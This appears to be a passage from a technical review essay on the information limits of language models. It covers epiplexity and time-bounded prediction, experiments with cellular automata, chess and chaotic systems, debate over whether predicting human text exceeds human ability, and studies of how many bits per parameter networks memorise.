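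So the gap at these lengths came mostly from how the models had learned to use their states. The same may be true of some of the difference between GPT-2 and Mamba on old books. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) proposes a more general conjecture to test, that recall failures within a state's capacity come from gaps in the training data. It says a real limit remains once the load exceeds that capacity.

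Many recent models avoid the limit by combining recurrent layers with some attention layers. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what each type of layer does in such hybrids. The experimenters let a model read a context, then kept either the attention layers' stored entries or the recurrent state and reset the other before the model continued with a question. They concluded that the model cannot look up specific items in the recurrent state.

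The recurrent part can still help attention find the right item. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves this for a copying task in which numbers in the input specify how far back to look. In a two-layer hybrid, the recurrent layer keeps track of the latest number, and the attention layer copies the token that many places back. The model's working memory grows with the distance it has to look back, and that distance can be much shorter than the input.

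## When limited computation makes the predictor larger than the source

A predictor that stores all the information it needs must still compute what the data imply for the next symbol. Legg's short universal predictor does this by brute force, which is already infeasible after 50 symbols. A reasonable time limit rules out this approach and can have two opposite effects on the predictor's size. No fast predictor can distinguish some data from pure noise, so the best fast predictor for them is tiny and has a high loss. Other data contain patterns that a fast predictor can exploit only by learning rules that aren't in the source's own program, so it may be larger than the source.

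### Output that looks random to every fast predictor

A *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that stretches a short random string, the key, into a much longer string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. JAX, a machine learning library, produces its random numbers simply by counting up from 1 and encrypting each number with the key.

Cryptographers usually call a program fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. A generator is secure if every fast test accepts its output almost exactly as often as it accepts real coin tosses. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no fast predictor can guess the next bit of its output from the previous ones noticeably better than chance.

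Suppose the key has 256 bits and the output has a million. A predictor with unlimited time could generate the output for all $2^{256}$ keys and discard the keys that disagree with the data. Each new bit would eliminate about half of the remaining keys, so after roughly 256 bits only the right key would remain and the rest of the sequence would be certain. This predictor's program is short and its total loss is about 256 bits, but it has to try about $10^{77}$ keys. A fast predictor can't do better than giving each bit a probability of 1/2, so it loses about 1 bit per output bit, or about a million bits in total.

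Someone who knows the key can predict every bit with a program only slightly longer than the generator. So a short, fast and perfect predictor exists for every key, but nobody can feasibly find it from the data.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They do if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography relies on these functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

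### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

The Kolmogorov complexity of the million generated bits is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, even though they look like a million coin tosses to every fast predictor. Finzi and colleagues therefore define two measures that depend on a time limit T. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to datasets within T steps, they choose the one with the shortest total description of the dataset X:

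$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbf{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. The *epiplexity* $S_T(X)$ is the length of the chosen program $P^*$. The *time-bounded entropy* $H_T(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with $P^*$, so it measures what remains unpredictable within the time limit.

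Suppose a 200-bit program has a loss of 1 bit per symbol on some data, while a 10,200-bit program has a loss of 0.9. The longer program saves 0.1 bits per symbol, so the total length of program and encoded data is shorter with it once there are more than 100,000 symbols. With a million symbols, the epiplexity is 10,200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 900,000 bits. If the longer program is too slow for the time limit, the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. Epiplexity therefore depends on the amount of data and the time limit as well as on the source.

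Within the time limit, the program must be able both to draw samples and to compute the probability of any given string. A pseudorandom generator can easily draw samples, but to compute the probability of a string, it would have to find out how many keys produce it. A source only has to generate data, whereas a predictor has to evaluate probabilities, and limited computation can make the second task much harder than the first. (Simply adding a time limit to sophistication would not capture this, because "run the input as a program and stop after T steps" would then serve as the model for every string.)

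For a generator that stretches k random bits to n bits, let ε be the largest difference between the rates at which any fast test accepts its output and real coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast predictors,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H \le n + c \quad\text{and}\quad S \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a trillion, the time-bounded entropy is at least 999,997 bits. The ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, because the key is the only random part. The epiplexity is close to zero, since the best fast model just treats all strings as equally likely.

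The proof turns any program that compresses the output into a test of randomness.

1. Take a fast program P and flag every string that it shortens by at least t bits, which means that P gives the string a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$.
2. Probabilities add up to 1, so P can flag at most $2^{n-t}$ strings. It therefore flags a string of real coin tosses with probability at most $2^{-t}$.
3. The generator is secure, so P flags its output with probability at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon$.
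4. Adding this up over all values of t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits on average.

A deterministic program has thus turned 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into about a million. This can't happen without a time limit, because a deterministic program never raises ordinary entropy and raises Kolmogorov complexity by at most about its own length.

In this example, limited computation makes the predictor smaller than the source, because the predictor doesn't contain the encryption routine. A short program with complicated output therefore requires a large predictor only if the output contains patterns that a fast predictor can use.

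### Estimating both quantities from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities with neural networks. They count the bits needed to describe how a network was trained, rather than the bits needed to write out its weights.

*Prequential coding* starts with two identical untrained networks, one for the sender and one for the receiver. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the network's probabilities, and both sides train on it. The sender then encodes the next batch with the slightly better network, and so on. By the end, the receiver has both the training data and an identical trained network. To estimate the network's share of the message, Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of bits that the same data would take with the final network:

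$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

$Z_i$ is the ith piece of data, $P_i$ is the network just before training on it, and $P_M$ is the final network. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits, however many parameters the network has. For coin tosses the loss never falls, and for an alternating sequence it falls almost at once, so both give a small area.

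Finzi and colleagues state that this method is not rigorous, for two reasons. The two code lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference is not necessarily a bound. Even with exact values, the argument would show only that a short description of the network exists, not that a program could decode it within the time limit.

*Requential coding* avoids both problems by using two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is usually a copy saved during training on the real data, and the student trains on samples that the teacher generates. The receiver can reproduce the student exactly if it has these samples. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so the sender doesn't have to send all the randomness in it. The number of bits sent is roughly the *divergence* between teacher and student, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode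 the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. For a coin toss, the divergence is zero if the two networks agree, and 0.53 bits if the teacher gives heads a probability of 90 per cent and the student 50 per cent.

Adding up the divergences over the training run gives the length of the student's description, apart from a small overhead per step. Decoding it requires repeating the training, which takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens. Running the student on the dataset then adds the usual 2N operations per token. Finzi and colleagues try many network sizes and training lengths, then choose the combination with the shortest total description for a given amount of computation.

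The prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, though the two methods tended to rank similar datasets the same way. Requential coding typically takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Both methods describe only networks that someone has trained, so they can't rule out a much shorter program that predicts just as well.

### Three simple rules with different results

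An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of these three states, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state.
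- Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's state, but flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

In one experiment, transformers were given a row of 64 cells of a cellular automaton and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. For rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low, because 48 steps of this rule move the whole row 48 places to the right. For rule 30, the loss did not fall at all, which gave the highest possible time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. For rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, which gave a large epiplexity and a moderate time-bounded entropy. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical, so their length can't explain the difference.

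However, the results depend on the choice of transformers as well as the amount of computation. Simulating 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates. Even the smallest transformer in the experiment, with one layer of width 16, performs more operations than that to predict one row. A short simulator would therefore meet the time limit and make no errors, so under the formal definition all three rules should have almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy. The transformers presumably failed on rule 30 because a network of at most nine layers can't easily apply a rule 48 times in succession.

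Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error but expect such errors to be minor in most cases, which seems too optimistic for these experiments. Their framework also allows restrictions other than a time limit, and the measurements better fit a version that considers only models that a particular training method can reach.

### Working backwards from the output

Predicting a source can require working backwards through a computation that is easy to run forwards but hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues tested this by drawing 32 random bits, applying four steps of rule 30, and training a model to predict the resulting row from all but the first h starting bits. The generating program needs only the rule and an instruction to delete h bits, but a good predictor has to infer the missing bits from the part of the output it has already seen.

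Since the h hidden bits have $2^h$ equally likely values, the lowest possible loss is about h bits per row. The trained transformers reached this loss for h from 0 to 5. The computation this took grew exponentially with h, as expected if the networks tested every possible value of the hidden bits and eliminated those that didn't fit. The experiment measured only loss and training compute, so it doesn't show that the networks did this. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, although the generating program hardly changed.

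A program that tries every value of the hidden bits is short for any h, but its running time doubles with each extra bit. There are 32 values to try for h = 5 and about $10^{30}$ for h = 100. This search makes inverting a function about as simple to describe as computing it when running time is unlimited, but a time limit may call for an entirely different method, which may not exist.

In another experiment, the hidden information was easy to infer. Each sequence came from a random *Markov chain*, a source in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table gave the probabilities of what follows each of the chain's eight symbols, with one column per symbol. The model received this table with h columns missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, it had to use the table for the symbols whose columns were present and estimate the probabilities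 for the others by counting what had followed them earlier in the sequence.

The table alone is enough when no columns are missing, and counting alone is enough when all eight are. For values of h in between, the networks' final loss matched that of a predictor that uses both methods, and the estimated epiplexity was higher than at either extreme. The networks learned to use the table first and to count later. The generating program never counts, because it always has the full table. This example therefore shows that a predictor may need a method the source doesn't use. It doesn't show that the predictor must be much larger than the source, because the counting rule is short.

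The order of the data can also determine whether a predictor has to work backwards. In a list where each entry contains two large primes and their product, a predictor that sees the primes first can multiply them to predict the product, but one that sees the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes. For primes of 1,024 bits, a predictor that can't factorise the product incurs about 1,000 bits of extra loss per entry, even though both orders contain the same information.

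Finzi and colleagues prove a general result about this gap, assuming that one-way functions exist that map each $n$-bit string to a different $n$-bit string. The time-bounded entropy of such a function's input and output is higher when the output comes first, and the gap grows faster than any fixed multiple of $\log n$. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe to be a one-way function. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forwards but not backwards.

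The same experiment with chess gives better evidence that a harder order can teach a model more. Transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters learned from records of online games. Some saw the moves and then predicted the final position, which the moves determine. Others saw the final position first and then predicted the moves that led to it. With enough computation, this reversed order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, but with little computation the difference disappeared. After further training on other tasks, models trained on the reversed order solved chess puzzles as well as the other models and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that at least some of the extra information was useful knowledge of positions, although higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task.

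### When more computation makes the model simpler

If a predictor needs extra rules only because it lacks time, giving it more time should eventually make them unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of rule 54. Direct models predicted only the final row. Looped models also predicted intermediate rows, which counted towards both their computation and their description length. Looped models that made 2, 4 or 8 predictions did no better than direct models, but those that made 16, one for every fourth row, did better.

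The direct models were better at first. As computation increased, their total description length fell and their epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the looped models suddenly became better, and both quantities dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped models had learned to simulate the rule step by step. They think the direct models had learned about gliders, which are patterns that move along the row at a constant speed, and about what happens when gliders collide. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from description lengths, not from examining the networks.

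Chess has a similar trade-off, which helps explain why AlphaZero's networks are so large. A short program could find the best move in any position by examining every possible continuation, but the search would take far too long. A short program could also repeat AlphaZero's training, given enough time. A program that has to move within seconds can do neither, so it must store the results of that training, which took AlphaZero tens of millions of parameters.

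Predicting chaotic systems also requires this kind of extra knowledge. The Lorenz system consists of three short equations, and its state traces out a shape like a butterfly's wings. Small differences between starting points grow so fast that a forecaster loses about 1.3 bits of information about the state per unit of time. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model starting coordinates with 10 bits of precision each and trained it to predict the state after about 43 bits had been lost. Knowing the starting point made almost no difference to the model's prediction loss, but the model still learned roughly how often the system visits each part of the shape. The equations determine this distribution, but computing it from them takes a long simulation, so a fast predictor has to store it.

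In principle, a simulation based on the laws of physics might predict natural data with a much shorter program than any current model. Finzi and colleagues argue that it would need far more computation than any real observer has, so for practical purposes natural data have high epiplexity. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) makes a similar point about markets, where a short generating program may be impossible to find before conditions change. In tests of models with up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. For all three, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total description length. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

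### How much of this has been proved

The experiments suggest that fast predictors can need more structure than their sources contain, but the proven results are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the data in bits.

The proof uses a source with a fixed key. The source sends a random number x together with $F(x)$, where F is a function that looks random to any fast program without the key. Each short program can predict F well for only a tiny fraction of the possible keys. There are few short programs, so for at least one key, none of them predicts F well. A model that contains this key predicts F perfectly and gives a shorter total description than any short program does, so the best model must be longer than all the short programs.

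This guarantees very little. For a million bits of data, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20 bits, and the argument doesn't identify a key that works. The theorem also doesn't show that the predictor is longer than the source, because the source's own program contains the key too.

The claim that a predictor may need to be much longer than its source remains a conjecture. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by any amount, even if the predictor has more time than the program took, but they give no proof. A proof would have to rule out every short program that is fast enough, including methods nobody has thought of.

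Conway's Game of Life shows why the conjecture is plausible. Each cell on a grid is either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, gliders that cross the grid, and guns that keep producing gliders. A predictor without enough time to simulate every step could instead learn a catalogue of these patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. Larger grids have room for more kinds of patterns, so the catalogue could grow without limit while the rules stay the same.

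Finzi and colleagues call such a system *epiplexity-emergent*. For a single step, a predictor with little time and one with more time have nearly the same epiplexity. For many steps, the predictor with less time has higher epiplexity, and the gap grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because even small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns.

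### Is predicting human text harder than writing it?

In 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known counterexample to the common argument that a language model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Near the end of a murder mystery, the text reveals who committed the crime, and a model that can predict the name must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist may never have had to do this because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, an author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. The reader has to reason in the opposite direction, as in the experiment with hidden bits.

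Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, extends the argument to text in general, which GPTs (OpenAI's language models) are trained to predict. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. It might also list *hashes*, scrambled codes that are easy to compute from a text but infeasible to reverse, each followed by the original text. Such pages are easy to write, but predicting them requires factoring the products or reversing the hashes. A scientific paper reports results that the researchers could not have foreseen. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. Predicting which mistake a person will make also takes more ability than making mistakes equally often.

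In Yudkowsky's final example, a person makes up a string of nonsense words, and a far more capable mind gives the correct last word a 20 per cent probability in advance. That mind could imitate the person convincingly while being more intelligent than them. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and that systems trained on it would probably not think as humans do. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* later used an example about doctors to argue that language models are not limited to the abilities of the smartest human writers.

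Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post accept that the training task has no ceiling at the human level but reject other parts of the argument. One objects that the title is about what the trained systems are, while the examples are only about the task. Another objection is that "being a human" isn't a task with a fixed level of difficulty either. Predicting one's own visual input perfectly would also be extraordinarily hard, yet people get by with modest success. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. If that theory is right, people also learn from a prediction task that no one could complete, so the difficulty of the task is little evidence of the learner's ability.

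Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was only rejecting the supposed ceiling at human level. On this reading, human-level ability isn't enough to minimise the loss, so further improvement can still lower it. The example of the primes is enough to show that this narrower claim is correct.

But a harder task doesn't always require a larger predictor. A program that factorises numbers by trying every divisor is only a few lines long, so predicting the list of primes perfectly takes more computation, not a longer program. If the primes are too large for any feasible method to find, the best fast predictor treats them as noise and can be small. Human text requires a larger predictor only where extra knowledge can replace computation that the predictor can't do within its limits. The murder mystery may be such a case, since knowing about motives, alibis and the conventions of the genre can narrow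 down the suspects without simulating the author's mind.

Training may also never reach the abilities that perfect prediction would require. If a novel has eight equally likely suspects, working out the murderer reduces the total loss by 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token in a book of 100,000 tokens. Much larger reductions elsewhere in the text can dominate training, although a general skill at drawing inferences would help with many other passages too. Some skills take too much training to learn. If the training needed in the rule 30 experiment doubled with each hidden bit, going from 5 hidden bits to 50 would multiply it by about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. A network that could infer all 50 would have a lower loss, but no feasible amount of this training would produce it.

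A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote in 2024 that the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. They also use synthetic data and human feedback, so a limit that applied only to text prediction would not necessarily apply to these models.

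## How much information the weights can hold

A predictor that doesn't have time to work out an answer may be able to store it instead, and a trained network stores answers in its weights. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits of information, but in most measurements trained networks hold only about 1 to 4 bits per parameter. That is much too little to store a modern training corpus. However, some sources contain so many unrelated facts that an accurate predictor has to store a lot of them.

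### Counting stored bits with random strings

A network that gives the correct value of $2^{100}$ may have stored it from a training example, or it may have learned to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training networks on random strings. Each string has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. No string helps to predict another, so a network that can encode a training string in fewer than 704 bits must have stored information about that string.

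The measurement works as follows:

1. Train a new network on n strings for a million steps.
2. Add up the code lengths of the strings under the trained network's probabilities, and subtract the total from 704n. The difference is the number of bits the network has memorised.
3. Repeat with larger sets until the number of memorised bits stops rising. The highest value is the network's capacity.

For example, a network that encodes 1,000 strings of 704 bits in 100 bits each has memorised 604,000 bits. The largest network in the published table, with 6.86 million parameters, memorised 25.1 million bits, which is 3.65 bits per parameter, or enough for about 36,000 complete strings. Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter overall.

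They trained hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from networks with 100,000 to 20 million. They used the larger networks to test related predictions about how well an observer can tell from a network's loss whether a text was in its training set. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, four of the six predictions were within about 0.03 of the result and the worst was off by 0.09. Because the predictions depend on the ratio of capacity to data, these results give the capacity figure some indirect support at larger sizes.

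### Why the figures differ

Four other studies used similar methods on different tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained networks on biographies of invented people. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts with a subject, a relation and an object. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used random labels to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it can handle new cases. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a network whose other weights stay fixed.

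| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 3.5 in 16-bit training, 3.8 in 32-bit |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, without any errors | 2.0 to 2.2 for the larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, in an adapter | 2.0 to 3.4 per trainable parameter |

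The tasks differ in what counts as stored information. In the biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes 16 bits. The city of birth, university, subject, employer and pronoun take between 1 and about 8 bits each. The total is 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name, so at 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about a million people takes about 24 million parameters. The count includes only these facts, not the wording of the biographies, which varies. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the networks can use the facts to answer questions, not just recite memorized text.

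Training time matters at least as much. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a small network on random strings, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time increased the amount stored by only a few per cent. A network also memorises more slowly as it fills up. Song and Ye fitted a formula in which a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorise a dataset that takes up a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 for one that takes up half.

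Useless text in the training data can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. With 100 exposures to each fact, the networks stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to one-half.

Greater numerical precision adds little capacity. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubles the size of the weights, but Morris and colleagues measured only a 9 per cent rise in capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing any stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

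Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, one attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one attached to the attention layers stored 2.03. The fixed network around an adapter can also limit how much it stores. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output layer's scale was too small to give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to adjust this scale, the same adapter stored 3.23.

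I can't identify one cause for the low figure of 0.785.

 

Song and Ye used networks with only two layers and a gated feed-forward block, which Allen-Zhu and Li found harder to train. Song and Ye's examples also had just one label each to store, worth about 7 bits, compared with 704 bits for a random string. Either difference could have affected their result.

Estimates of how much each parameter stores can depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width, which seems to exceed what a fixed number of bits per parameter would allow. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. A network of width 19 memorised all of it with 4,617 parameters, not counting the embedding table, which holds 19 numbers for each entity. This would be about 150 bits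 per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. With the table included, the network has about 321,000 parameters and stores an average of 2.2 bits per parameter.

Theorems that count parameters without limiting their precision can also imply a much higher capacity per parameter. For example, Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough to memorise N labelled sequences. A million random yes-or-no labels carry a million bits, so a network that memorised them with 1,000 parameters would need to hold 1,000 bits in each parameter.

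All the figures in the table therefore depend on the training method. Training may fail to find the most compact way of storing the data, so each figure is a lower bound on what the network could hold. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks had to be much wider than with fuller tuning, and they no longer benefited from regularities such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling".

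### Why a model cannot store its corpus

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters holds 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Suppose it trains on a trillion tokens, each carrying 3 bits of information that general patterns can't predict. The corpus then contains 3 trillion bits of such information, about 830 times as much as the network can hold. The conclusion that the network can't store all of it doesn't depend on the exact number of bits per token. Even if every parameter held a full 32 bits, the corpus would still contain about 94 times as much as the network could hold.

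Real models can store an even smaller share of their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store less than 0.002 bits per token.

A model can still recite particular passages. The billion-parameter network has room for 1.2 billion tokens at 3 bits each, which is 0.12 per cent of the corpus but equivalent to 12,000 novels of 100,000 tokens. In practice, it has less room for passages, because the weights also have to hold grammar, general knowledge and skills. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this structured knowledge crowds out random facts, so that the budget for them is orders of magnitude below the parameter count.

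### From memorising to generalising

A network that can't store all its examples can still reduce its loss by learning what they have in common. Morris and colleagues tested this with deduplicated passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the network encoded it in fewer bits than a stronger reference model did, so that general knowledge of English would not count.

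As the dataset grew towards a network's capacity, the network's loss on new text rose. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss fell rapidly and the network memorised less about individual passages. One explanation is that a full network can only improve by using the same stored information for several passages. With enough data, the networks completed training passages correctly no more often than unseen passages, which suggests that nearly all the remaining correct completions came from general patterns.

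Networks can also generalise when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Song and Ye trained networks to divide whole numbers modulo a prime, using arithmetic in which results wrap around as on a clock. For the prime 113, the training set contains 6,328 answers, which would take about 43,000 bits to store as a list. Some networks with more than enough capacity to store this list learned the general rule straight away. Larger ones memorised the list first and learned the rule later.

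According to Song and Ye, this happens because larger networks memorise faster, and beyond a certain size they memorise before they generalise. The size at which the measured times for memorising and generalising crossed was correlated with the size at which the delay began, though the two sizes did not match exactly. Capacity therefore determines whether a network can memorise its data, but whether it does so before generalising depends partly on how fast it learns.

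The training method also affects what a network stores. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in the training set for an adapter that had enough capacity to hold them. Training directly on the correct answers stored 92 per cent of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own correct answers, stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so was rarely rewarded for one.

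### When an accurate learner has to memorise

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that some sources require a model to memorise individual examples, so memorisation is not necessarily a failure to find the general pattern. He counts a label as memorised if a model trained with the example predicts it, but a model trained without that example probably would not.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common species of insect, and a learner sees 10,000 labelled photographs chosen at random. About 37 per cent of the species appear exactly once, and another 37 per cent don't appear at all. The learner can't be expected to name the missing species. But if it ignores the species it has seen only once, it will fail on about 74 per cent of new photographs instead of 37 per cent. It has to remember single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

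Feldman's argument applies to data with a *long tail*, in which many rare groups together make up a substantial share of the cases. With only ten equally common species, each would typically appear about 1,000 times, and no single photograph would matter much. The argument also assumes that the common groups reveal little about the rare ones. If a general rule gave the name of every insect, the learner could store the rule instead of individual examples.

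The learner can't easily memorize only the useful examples. As *SoK* (2023) explains, a mislabelled photograph looks the same during training as the only photograph of a rare species. A learner that memorizes the rare photograph will also memorize the mislabelled one. Memorizing wrong labels can reduce accuracy if there are many of them, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

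An accurate learner may have to store far more about its training examples than their labels, which are only a few bits each. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) describe prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must retain nearly all the information about a large share of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of model.

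A simplified example shows why a learner may need to store irrelevant details. Each member of a group has 1,000 yes-or-no features. All members share the same values for 100 of them, and the other 900 are random. A learner sees one member from each of two groups and must then assign a new member to the right group. It can't know which 100 features matter, so its best strategy is to count how many features the new member shares with each stored example. On average, 550 will match for the right group and 500 for the wrong one. If the learner keeps all 1,000 features, 90 per cent of which are noise, it makes an error about 1 per cent of the time. If it keeps only half, the error rate rises to about 5 per cent.

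More examples remove the need for most of this storage. Two members of the same group will differ on about 450 of the 900 random features, so the learner can discard those 450. After ten members, only about two random features will still seem potentially relevant. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorisation necessary in settings with many yes-or-no features when the learner has only one relevant example.

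These theorems set a minimum number of bits that the weights must hold, whatever the architecture, but only for learners that must be nearly optimal on data with many isolated cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* points out that it is unclear how far they apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that stored cases may also be useful outside their own group, because a model can combine memorised rare features to handle new combinations.

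### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Obscure facts are an example of isolated cases. The year a small museum opened doesn't follow from anything else, so a model that gives the year without looking it up must have stored it. Storing it takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it.

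The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as founding years and the work of little-known computer scientists. The final analysis excludes 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to estimate a model's size from its score. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a fit to the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of the estimate.

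The 1,400 questions are useful because they sample a vast number of similarly obscure facts, and the link to size comes from the comparison with other models. Storage capacity alone wouldn't give the estimate, because the answers, at 9 bits each, would all fit into about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

This makes the estimates sensitive to anything else that affects the score. A change of 8 points shifts the estimated size by a factor of 3.2, and a model that refuses to answer when it is unsure can lose far more than 8 points. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

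The first version of the study gave much larger estimates for the leading models, including nearly 10 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reran the analysis and found two main problems:

- Wrong answers cost points, but the code raised any negative score for a level of difficulty to zero, although the paper said it did not. This flattered small models, which guess more often. Without this correction, scores rise more steeply with size, so a high score corresponds to a smaller model.
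- About 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some asked about a researcher who shared a name with others, for example.

Fixing both problems reduced the estimates for the top models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The post presents the new figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate. In reply, Li listed ten combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised study no longer penalises wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. Even this range may be too narrow, since only two of the models used for calibration have more than a trillion parameters.

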